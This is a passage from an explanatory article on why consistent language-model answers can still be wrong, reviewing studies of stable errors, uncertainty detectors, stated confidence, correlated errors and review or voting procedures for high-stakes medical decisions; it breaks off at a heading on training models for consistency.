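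Testing it would also take a lot of computation. The number of masked versions doubles with each added word, so a 12-word question needs 4,096 of them, and for longer texts the researcher has to group words or leave some out of the analysis. Both methods also compare two prompts that someone has already chosen and run, so they can explain a flip only after the user can see whether the answer changed.

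## Why a consistent answer may still be wrong

When a model's answer flips, the user can tell that it is unreliable. The user gets no such warning when the model makes the same error every time, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did when it misapplied the definition of kidney injury in all five runs of the discharge case. The larger the share of a model's errors that are consistent, the less a user can rely on consistency as a sign that an answer is correct.

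### Four kinds of case

Suppose a patient needs admission, so the correct answer is "yes". A doctor sees one prediction, and could in principle ask for ten more.

| Kind of case | Ten more runs | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 10 yes | The answer repeats |
| Stable and wrong | 10 no | The answer repeats |
| Unstable, right on this run | 6 yes, 4 no | The answer is uncertain |
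| Unstable, wrong on this run | 6 yes, 4 no | The answer is uncertain |

Repetition separates the top two rows from the bottom two, but it cannot separate the top two from each other. If a run is right with probability p and there are two possible answers, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the chance that all the runs agree. All eight runs agree 92% of the time whether the model gets the case right 99% of the time or wrong 99% of the time. More runs only make the doctor surer of what the model's usual answer is. To find out whether that answer is right, the doctor needs other information, such as the patient's outcome, a specialist's opinion or the model's record on similar cases.

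That record can be put into a formula. Let R be the share of cases that are stable and right, W the share that are stable and wrong, and U the share that are unstable. Let q be the chance that a single run is right on an unstable case. Then

accuracy of a single-pass prediction = R + qU

accuracy of a stable answer = R / (R + W)

Consider two models that each decide 1,000 patients. Both are unstable on 240 of them and right half the time on those.

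| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 700 | 400 |
| Stable and wrong | 60 | 360 |
| Single-pass accuracy | 82% | 52% |
| Accuracy when the answer is stable | 92% | 53% |
| Share of single-pass errors that are stable | 33% | 75% |

The models are equally consistent, but a stable answer from A is much better evidence of correctness than one from B. Agreement is informative only to the extent that R / (R + W) exceeds q, and calculating either number requires knowing the correct answers for a sample of cases.

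### Sixteen models on eight benchmarks

Ganesh and colleagues sorted benchmark questions in nearly this way. They separated stable correct answers from stable errors but put both kinds of unstable answer in one category, "randomness", because an answer that is right only under some prompts carries the same risk as one that is wrong only under some prompts. They tested 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

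Each benchmark varied the prompt differently. TruthfulQA questions came with six worked examples in 50 different orders, Med-HALT questions had their options in 20 different orders, and Wiki-FACTOR, a set of statements from Wikipedia, had ten automatic paraphrases. A question counted as stable if the pairwise agreement between its answers was at least 0.8. With this many prompts, the model could answer differently on about one prompt in ten and the question would still count as stable.

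On Med-HALT, 31% to 70% of the questions got more than one answer, depending on the model, and the share was above half for ten of the 16 models. For four models, more than half the answers changed even though accuracy had a standard deviation under half a percentage point.

The published figures also set a minimum for the number of stable errors. If a question gets the same answer under every prompt, that answer is either always right or always wrong. The share that is always right cannot exceed the average accuracy, so

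share always wrong ≥ 1 − share that changed − accuracy

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Answers that changed | Always wrong, at least | As a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 22.9% | 57.0% | 71% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, Med-HALT | 29.0% | 52.3% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 72% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | 34.4% | 53% |

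Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA are mostly stable and that errors on Med-HALT are far more random. The TruthfulQA results strongly support the first claim. When GPT-NeoX-20B gave the same answer under all 50 prompts, it was right at most 26% of the time. On Med-HALT the pattern varies by model, and more than half of Llama3-8B-Instruct's errors there were also stable.

The benchmarks differ partly because TruthfulQA's questions are based on popular misconceptions. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Its unstable answers on Med-HALT were mostly numbers. For example, it chose one, two, three or four as the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of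 the options.

One Med-HALT question shows that the more consistent model isn't always safer. It describes a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B switched between drugs when the answer options changed position, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who reran the question this way would have noticed a problem only with Llama3-8B.

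Some stable errors come from flaws in the dataset rather than the model. The answer key marks "Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi" as a wrong answer to a question about American winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, although Fermi became a US citizen. Another question asks for a diagnosis from a photograph of a rash, but the dataset does not include the photograph.

The most extreme result comes from FEVER, a set of factual claims with two possible labels. Bloom-7.1B gave the same label under all 50 prompts for 99.4% of the claims, but its accuracy was 50.0%. It probably gave one label to almost every claim.

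### Detectors and retrieved documents

Some detectors try to flag false answers without looking anything up. Ganesh and colleagues tested four of them. The first measures how improbable the chosen option was, the second how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, and the third how similar the model's internal states were for the question and the answer. The fourth uses the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

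Researchers averaged a detector's scores separately over each model's right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across 16 models. They repeated the test for stable and unstable answers. Using four detectors and three benchmarks, they ran 12 tests of each kind. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

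All six successful tests were on Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, no detector separated right answers from wrong ones. This fits the arithmetic, because a detector of uncertainty can find errors only where errors and uncertainty occur together. The paper's summary that detectors find "consistency, not correctness" slightly overstates the result, because half the tests for correctness succeeded. The p-values don't measure how well a detector would work on a single answer, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some of a detector's predictive power.

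Giving the model relevant documents reduced errors by adding outside information, but it also made some consistently wrong answers inconsistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct had usually given 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. The search software found a document with the correct year, 1989, for only some paraphrases of the prompt. The model changed its answer to 1989 only when it had that document, so its answers improved while their pairwise agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.45. A hospital that monitored only consistency would have counted this improvement as a decline.

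All 16 models date from 2021 to 2024, so the earlier caution about GPT-NeoX-20B's percentages applies to the whole study. The prompts varied only in structure and wording, and none assigned a role, so the study does not measure how many stable errors a change of role would expose.

### Evidence that agreement predicts accuracy

Agreement can still be a useful guide to accuracy if most stable answers are right. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested this with roles in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*. In each of 200 cases, the model had to choose which of two candidates was more similar to a story. They wrote 31 personas, from a postcolonial critic to a taxi driver, and ran each one ten times per case at temperature 1 on three open models.

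The paper measured consistency as the share of a persona's ten runs that gave its most common answer, averaged over the personas. The correlation between a case's consistency and its accuracy was 0.53, compared with only 0.10 for the confidence that the models stated in words or numbers. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.61 for what seems to be the same correlation with consistency, but the difference is large either way. Within each of the 31 personas, too, the more consistent answers were more often right.

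The correlation does not help with choosing a persona, because the more consistent personas were not significantly more accurate in any of the three models. High consistency also does not mean high accuracy. With Gemma 3 27B, a persona's runs matched its usual answer 92% of the time, but a single answer was right only 72% of the time. A vote of all 31 personas on that model raised accuracy only to about 74.5%, because the personas mostly made the same mistakes.

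Part of the correlation may also come from the answer key. People judging these stories often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33), so the "correct" answer is sometimes the more popular reading. Models may agree with each other and with the key on the stories that everyone reads the same way.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested more capable models on questions with more definite answers. Four models, acting as agents that could search for and open documents, each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Each question required facts from more than one document. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The table gives percentages of the 200 questions. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the most common answer across the ten runs. Rows add up to less than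 100% because the table omits questions with exactly three sequences.

| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Share of all errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 5.5% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 25% |

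For every model, individual runs were right more often on consistent questions (82% to 87% of the time) than on inconsistent ones (41% to 65%). But Claude, the most accurate model, also had the largest share of errors that a consistency check would have missed.

Easy questions could produce both consistent behaviour and right answers, so Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. On easy questions, consistent behaviour was still associated with higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 percentage points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude, which got over 90% right whether or not it behaved consistently. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

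Difficulty therefore explains much of the effect, though perhaps slightly less than these figures suggest. A model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty rating, so controlling for difficulty removes some of the variation in accuracy that consistency is supposed to predict. How much difficulty explains matters less to a user with one case, because disagreement is a reason for caution even if it only indicates that the question is hard.

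When a model behaved consistently on a hard question, its answer was usually marked wrong (52 of 61 model-question pairs). This is partly because a question counted as hard only if the models usually got it wrong. Also, about 30% of the 52 answers were correct but written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Mehta's measure compares the agent's actions rather than its answers, and two runs can search differently but reach the same conclusion. When three runs gave the same answer, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. Gemini was right 73.4% of the time when its three runs agreed, barely more than the 72.2% for a single run, although its action sequences had been the most informative of any model's.

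### Agreement or stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is would take less computation than running it ten times to see how consistent its answers are. Researchers usually compare stated confidence and consistency by their *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. On 100 of the agent questions, Mehta found AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency and 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

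A model's stated confidence is itself a prediction that can change with the prompt. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with points lost for a wrong answer. Correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet passed on over a quarter of those questions when given the choice.

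The study also shows that the choice of score can favour the wrong signal. Ghosh and colleagues found that adjusted stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement between ten samples, meaning that its values were closer to the actual accuracy, because it stayed near the average. A model that is right 28% of the time and reports 28% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Agreement did twice as well on *resolution* (0.064 against 0.032), which measures how far accuracy varies between answers with different scores.

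Models that reason at length before answering may be different. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of this kind, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They calculated stated confidence over several runs by averaging the values from the runs that gave the majority answer. The combined signal is the average of that figure and the share of runs that gave the majority answer.

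| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science (average) | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities (average) | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Health | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.762 |
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

Stated confidence did better on average, and combining the two signals over two runs did better than using either alone over eight runs. Law was an exception, where stated confidence did only slightly better than chance.

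This comparison puts agreement at a disadvantage because two runs can only agree or disagree. All the cases on which they agree are therefore tied, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Stated confidence can rank the tied cases, which probably explains much of the gain from combining the two measures. However, Mehta found no gain from adding stated confidence to consistency, so the benefit may depend on the model and on how the confidence question is worded.

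Neither consistency nor stated confidence directly measures whether an answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence follows how firmly a model is committed to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right, including in reasoning models. A model committed to a false belief may therefore repeat it in every run and report high confidence each time.

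### Perfect repetition, wrong list

*When Stability Fails* compares models with a standard statistical program on data from lung cancer samples. Each model received a table of genes and had to list those whose false discovery rate, a measure of statistical significance, was above 0.05 and at most 0.10. Thirty-five genes met this criterion, and finding them only requires reading a column of numbers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran ten times at temperature zero, and their lists hardly changed between runs.

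But the lists were wrong. Their overlap with the correct list (genes in both divided by genes in either) was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini and 0 for Claude. Gemini's list contained all 35 correct genes, so an overlap of 0.28 means it had about 125 genes in total. The data contained 127 genes with a rate between 0.05 and 0.15, so Gemini may have used the wrong upper limit every time.

Other results in the paper are less clear. In one task, the models had to pick the 20 most promising borderline genes by both significance and effect size. GPT-5.2's overlap with the reference was only 0.14, but the reference ranked genes by significance alone, so a model that followed the instructions should have differed from it. In another task, the paper reports that Claude failed to find the genes below a rate of 0.05, but the data had none, so the correct answer was an empty list.

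Claude's overlap was zero in all of these tasks, and when ranking genes it produced 20 names per run that were not in the table. The model could have made these errors by itself, or the table could have failed to reach it properly. Repeating the run would not reveal such a fault either, because it would affect every run. The study shows that stable errors occur in capable models but not how common they are, because it used one dataset and high stability is unsurprising at temperature zero.

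In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted *self-consistent* errors, where the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues in newer models, rerunning a question will reveal a shrinking share of their errors.

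A detector based on how much a model's answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since errors that do not vary cannot vary more than correct answers. For self-consistent errors, a classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a second model's hidden states raised this to 0.81 to 0.93. This method can therefore detect some self-consistent errors, but it requires access to hidden states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

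Choosing the most consistent model does not prevent wrong answers. In a medical analysis, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes than others with the same benchmark performance. This is a difference between models, so it does not mean that a given model's more consistent answers are worse.

### When runs share their errors

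Agreement among runs is evidence that an answer is correct to the extent that the runs' errors are independent. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how easily runs can lose that independence. Seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate in which each model received the others' verdicts and reasons. The study determined which programs were actually correct by running them against a full set of tests.

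Among the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and to 99.3% after three, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority was wrong on 24 programs before the debate, 8 of them unanimously, and on 22 afterwards, all of them unanimously.

Shu describes the lost disagreement as a signal that had flagged two thirds of the errors, but about 60% of these programs had split votes, so the signal was less useful than that figure suggests. The majority was wrong on 9% of the programs with split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. However, these programs were easier than average, because unreadable verdicts had removed many of the contested ones. On all 600 programs in the first round, the majority was right on 65.3% of those with a four-to-three vote and 85.5% of the rest, so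 a close vote did indicate a higher risk of error.

Most of the increase in unanimity occurred without a debate. On 280 programs, Shu asked the judges to reconsider carefully without showing them any other verdict or any test result. Unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, compared with about 94% after a round of full debate. The reason isn't clear, but the request may have pushed all the judges towards the same default verdict. Because it gave them no new evidence about the programs, a hospital that asks a model to reconsider under several roles should not treat the second set of answers as further confirmation.

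Using different models makes shared errors less likely, but studies differ on how much. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. On questions with three wrong options, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the one-third expected from random choice.

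Two models can share few errors and still usually agree when both are wrong. Suppose one model makes 100 stable errors, and a second model answers 89 of those questions correctly but gives the same wrong answer as the first on nine of the other 11. The second model helps on the 89 questions it gets right, but on the nine shared errors the models' agreement is misleading.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that wrong answers matched more often when two models came from the same company or were both highly accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less independent checks on each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong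 in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had influenced the other.

Agreement is most informative when errors come from chance, such as when the model guesses at a half-known fact or a small change of wording decides a close call. It is least informative when every run shares the same source of error, such as a misconception, a misread instruction or an incomplete record. The physician and administrator prompts use the same model and the same facts, so their agreement cannot rule out a mistake in the model or the facts.

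## Whether to trust a single answer in a high-stakes decision

A doctor who asks a model once whether a patient needs admission has only that answer to go on. The argument against acting on it has three premises:

1. A decision about a person should depend on the facts of the case and on priorities that someone has chosen openly.
2. Several prompts are equally reasonable for the case, so the choice among them is arbitrary.
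3. The prediction for this case depends on which of those prompts the doctor uses.

If all three are true, a single prediction does not justify the decision, because an equally reasonable prompt would have supported the opposite decision. The same is true when the answer changes by chance between runs.

The argument does not apply to roles that represent different priorities, because the choice between them is not arbitrary and the hospital should make it openly. It also does not apply to cases that get the same answer under every reasonable prompt, but the doctor cannot tell from one answer whether this patient is such a case.

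*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that choosing between setups with similar accuracy can change the answer in an individual case. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight setups that differed in details such as worked examples and output format. Accuracy against human coding ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and no two setups differed significantly. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different topics under different setups. In one question, an MP described a women's refuge in financial crisis and asked for support for women facing violence from their partners. GPT-4o classified it as law and crime under five setups and as social welfare under the other three.

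Chance explains only part of this. When Yorke ran the default setup five times unchanged, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once. But the reruns came about five months after the main experiment, so the model may have changed in between.

A model that is right on 60% of its unstable yes/no cases provides some evidence about each of them, though too little to settle a serious decision alone. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models diverge significantly on a case, they cannot make a meaningful decision about it. That conclusion is too strong when the answers are still right more often than wrong.

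### Choosing the best prompt

A developer could reply that the choice need not be arbitrary, because testing can identify the best prompt. This is a good reply when one prompt is measurably better, but it may not help much with a disputed case. Suppose prompt A is more accurate than prompt B on yes/no questions, and they disagree on a share D of the cases. Exactly one of them is right on each of those cases, so

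share of disagreements that A gets right = ½ × (1 + (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / D)

If prompt A is 90% accurate, prompt B is 85% accurate and they disagree on 15% of patients, A is right in two thirds of the disagreements. A hospital should prefer A, but A is still wrong for one in three of the patients on whom the prompts disagree.

Sadrieh found that the best prompt on average may be a poor one for a particular case. An exception was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where a few phrasings did badly on nearly all the examples, so dropping them would have helped. But the best phrasing for one model was often not the best for another. Two small models had the same best phrasing on only about 30% of the datasets, so a developer who changes models would need to search for the best phrasing again.

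### Experts disagree too

Human decisions also vary. *What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency* (2025), an article in the National Law Review, cites a study of American federal judges in 1986–87, which found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which expert teams reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases and disagreed on whether surgery was possible and how to treat the patient.

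Human experts vary too, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model. But hospitals and courts use second opinions, appeals and meetings of specialists partly because one expert's judgment may be unreliable. A model is easier to check this way because in a new session it has no access to its earlier answer unless someone supplies it, whereas a doctor who sees the same record twice may remember the first decision.

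The National Law Review article argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns, such as the effects of fatigue, while a model's inconsistency is random noise. In its tests, which repeated each task 1,000 times, the best of four models gave matching reasoning and conclusions only 57% of the time on complex legal tasks.

The distinction is useful but overstated, because the effect of a prompt can be highly repeatable. When the variation is random, a few more runs will often reveal it, which makes it easier to handle than a judge's settled habits.

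### Close cases have to be settled somehow

A hospital must either admit a patient or send them home, even if the evidence is evenly balanced. One could argue that any decision is then partly arbitrary, so the model's answer is as good as any other. This is the most persuasive of the objections when a case really is balanced, because a reviewer couldn't do better than the model.

Even then, the hospital could adopt an open rule, such as admitting patients when in doubt. That would treat similar patients alike, rather than letting incidental wording in the prompt decide. Many unstable cases are also not balanced in this sense. The record may omit a fact that a doctor could look up, or the case may be difficult only for that model. Whether to refer unstable cases to a person therefore depends on how often the reviewer would do better than the model and how much the review would cost.

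### When a system declines to answer

Cooper and colleagues' system of 101 retrained classifiers gives the majority prediction for a person only if the pairwise agreement reaches a chosen threshold. They designed it to abstain otherwise because a majority vote cannot remove the arbitrariness when the classifiers are evenly split. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.75. With eight runs, a 7–1 split would just meet that threshold and a 6–2 split would fall short.

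On Old Adult, a widely used census dataset, individual classifiers were wrong 17% of the time on average. The error rate was close to 40% for the people on whom the classifiers disagreed and the system abstained, and 8% for everyone else.

Somebody else then has to decide the remaining cases, which would be almost half of the COMPAS cases. Cooper and colleagues also tried combining classifiers into groups first and then measuring agreement between the groups' majority predictions. This version abstained less often, but it got 14% of the cases it answered on Old Adult wrong. A hospital that took several majority votes and then checked only whether they agreed would face a similar trade-off.

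A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. On the Old Adult dataset, it abstained more often for men. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions, and they rarely saw such differences in other datasets. Whether it is better in a hospital depends on what happens after the system abstains, because a group that is referred more often may also wait longer.

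These experiments varied the training data rather than the prompt, but Yorke's data show a similar pattern for prompts. On the 908 questions where all eight setups agreed, their shared answer matched the human coding 79% of the time. On the other 291, the published figures imply that the default setup's answer matched it only about 41% of the time.

### A procedure for referring cases

A hospital could apply these findings as follows:

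1. Before running any cases, write down the question, the priorities and the full set of roles and wordings. Include only prompts that the hospital would be willing to use. If staff can drop prompts later, they can make almost any case look stable.
2. Run every prompt at least twice on each case with the same model version, and more often where a mistake would be serious, because a few matching runs can easily miss a less common answer.
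3. Give each case a consistency score, such as pairwise agreement, and count a refusal as an answer.
4. Use cases with known answers to choose the score below which a person must decide.
5. Send a person every case below that threshold, plus a random sample of the cases above it.
6. Report the prompts, model version, number of runs, threshold and excluded cases, as well as anything that nobody tested.

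The threshold needs a safety margin because the labelled sample may, by chance, contain too few errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps this bound within a target. If 320 labelled cases pass a threshold and 16 of their answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% upper bound is about 7.5%. If only 40 cases pass and two answers are wrong, the observed rate is the same but the bound is about 15%. The bound applies to an average over similar cases, so it guarantees nothing about one patient and may not hold at a different hospital.

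A threshold for sending answers to review may be useless outside the setup it was chosen for. Yorke tested a rule that sent an answer for review if the model's highest topic probability at a selected token was below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0% of answers in the default setup, 0.9% when the model reasoned first, and at most 41.0% in any of the eight setups. The difference is probably partly because the software sometimes read the probability before the model had given its final topic. Staff should set the threshold again whenever they change the prompt, the output format or the model.

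Reviewers need the patient's record as well as the model's explanation. Jo and colleagues found that the models' explanations were fluent and used appropriate clinical language whether or not the recommendation matched the specialists' decision. They advise checking each stated fact against the original reports.

Checking a random sample of stable cases is the only step in this list that looks for stable errors in routine use. If 5% of the stable answers are wrong, checking 100 of them will reveal five errors on average.

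### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital tests this procedure on 1,000 patients whose correct decisions it later learns. The predictions are stable for 800 patients and 95% accurate for them. They are unstable for the other 200, where a single run is right 60% of the time. Single-pass predictions are therefore right for

800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.60 = 880 patients

or 88%. Of the 120 errors, 80 are among the unstable cases and 40 among the stable ones. The table compares this invented example with Yorke's real data, counting a question as stable if all eight setups gave it the same topic. "Right" there means matching the human coding, which is sometimes debatable.

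| | Invented patients | Questions to prime ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cases | 800 of 1,000 | 908 of 1,199 |
| Accuracy on stable cases | 95% | 79% |
| Accuracy on unstable cases | 60% | 41% |
| Errors among unstable cases | 80 | 173 |
| Errors among stable cases | 40 | 191 |
| Share of errors that referral would miss | 33% | 52% |

Referring the 200 unstable patients removes 80 errors from automatic decision, but it does not correct them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates these two steps. Let g be the share of cases referred and e the share of those on which the model was wrong. Let r be the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and h the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Then

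change in accuracy = g × (e × r − (1 − e) × h)

Here g is 0.2 and e is 0.4. If the reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong answers and changes 10% of the right ones to wrong, accuracy rises by 0.2 × (0.36 − 0.06), or 6 percentage points. The hospital then makes 940 correct decisions instead of 880. A reviewer who is right on only 60% of these patients would not improve accuracy. A perfect reviewer would bring the total to 960, because 40 errors remain among the stable cases.

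Review helps much more when it targets the unstable cases. A random 200 patients would include about 24 errors rather than 80, and the same reviewer would increase the number of correct decisions by only about four rather than 60.

The pilot also needs enough errors to show an improvement. Sethi notes that a reviewer who only corrects wrong answers cannot change more outcomes than the model got wrong. With a standard exact test for paired results, five corrections and no new errors give a p-value of 0.06, while six give 0.03. So a pilot with only four model errors could not produce a significant result, even with a perfect reviewer.

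### Majority voting

Instead of asking a person, the hospital could take the most common answer across several runs. This works well when each run is more likely to be right than wrong. If each run has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of nine independent runs is right 73% of the time. If each run has a 30% chance, the majority is right only 10% of the time, which is worse than using a single run.

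The benefit of voting for the 200 unstable patients therefore depends on how the 60% accuracy is distributed among them. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.6 for every patient, voting raises the number of correct decisions from 120 to about 147. If it is 0.8 for 120 of the patients and 0.3 for the other 80, a single run is still right for 120 on average, but voting raises that to only about 126.

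A vote across roles can also mislead, because the result may depend mostly on which roles the hospital included. If six of nine roles make the model too reluctant to admit patients, those six can decide the vote, and the result may still look like a compromise between perspectives.

Using different models brings more independence, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority label from 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

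effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

where k is the number of models. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These comparisons slightly favor the best member, because Kohli identified it after seeing the results. The average model was right on about 67.5% of the original pairs, about 4.5 points below the panel. The panel's unanimous answers were more reliable, at 90.9%, but nine independent judges of this quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

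*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss for a panel of ten judges, whose votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of its most accurate models were more strongly correlated, at 0.56 on average. Mixing those models with open-weight ones gave the most accurate votes of any combination tested. Giving one model nine roles probably provides less independence than either panel, although neither study measured this.

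Asking the same model for a replacement answer may not help either. In one of Sethi's experiments with a small model, agreement across rewordings separated successes from failures almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). When agreement was low, a program replaced the answer with a new sample from the same model. Every outcome was the same as with a single answer, although the program made more than four times as many calls. In a later test with a larger model, the program never replaced any of the 60 answers to mathematics problems, so that test did not measure whether replacement works.

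### Four identical questions about each cancer patient

Jo and colleagues provide a clinical example of both instability and voting. They used 107 consecutive cases of liver, bile duct or pancreatic cancer from a South Korean hospital, where a board of specialists had already decided on treatment. Four models read a summary of each case and chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The researchers asked each model the same question four times in separate sessions, through the ordinary web interfaces a doctor might use.

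| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Pairwise agreement | First answer matched the board | Average over four runs | Most frequent answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |

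Two doctors who each asked GPT-4o about the same patient would have received different treatment recommendations almost a third of the time. A study with one run per case would also have ranked GPT-4o first, even though it was the least stable model and averaged well below Gemini over four runs.

Each model's most frequent answer across runs matched the board 2 to 7 percentage points more often than its average run did, depending on the model. This may overstate the benefit of voting, because Jo and colleagues excluded the 5 to 10 cases per model in which no single answer was the most frequent. Voting raised Claude's agreement with the board from 48.6% in the first run to 66.3%, but much of that difference comes from an unusually poor first run.

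Agreement with the board is a weak test of these models. The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that recommended chemotherapy to everyone would have been perfectly consistent and agreed with the board 72% of the time. The models did much worse at identifying the patients for whom the board chose surgery. The scoring also compared only the first treatment in each plan, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as disagreement with immediate surgery.

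In 17 cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision, so no vote among those answers could have matched it. Such cases were more common when the specialists had little confidence in their decision, though that group included only seven patients. Some of the models' answers may therefore have been reasonable alternatives. The study did not vary the model's role, and GPT-5.2's website may have sent repeated questions to different versions of the model.

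In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) assessed 31 studies against ten criteria, including repeated queries. Models agreed with specialists most often on common cancers with clear guidelines and less often on rare or complex ones. Konzmann and colleagues conclude that the models can assist with routine cases but are not reliable enough to decide alone.

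### Training a model to be consistent

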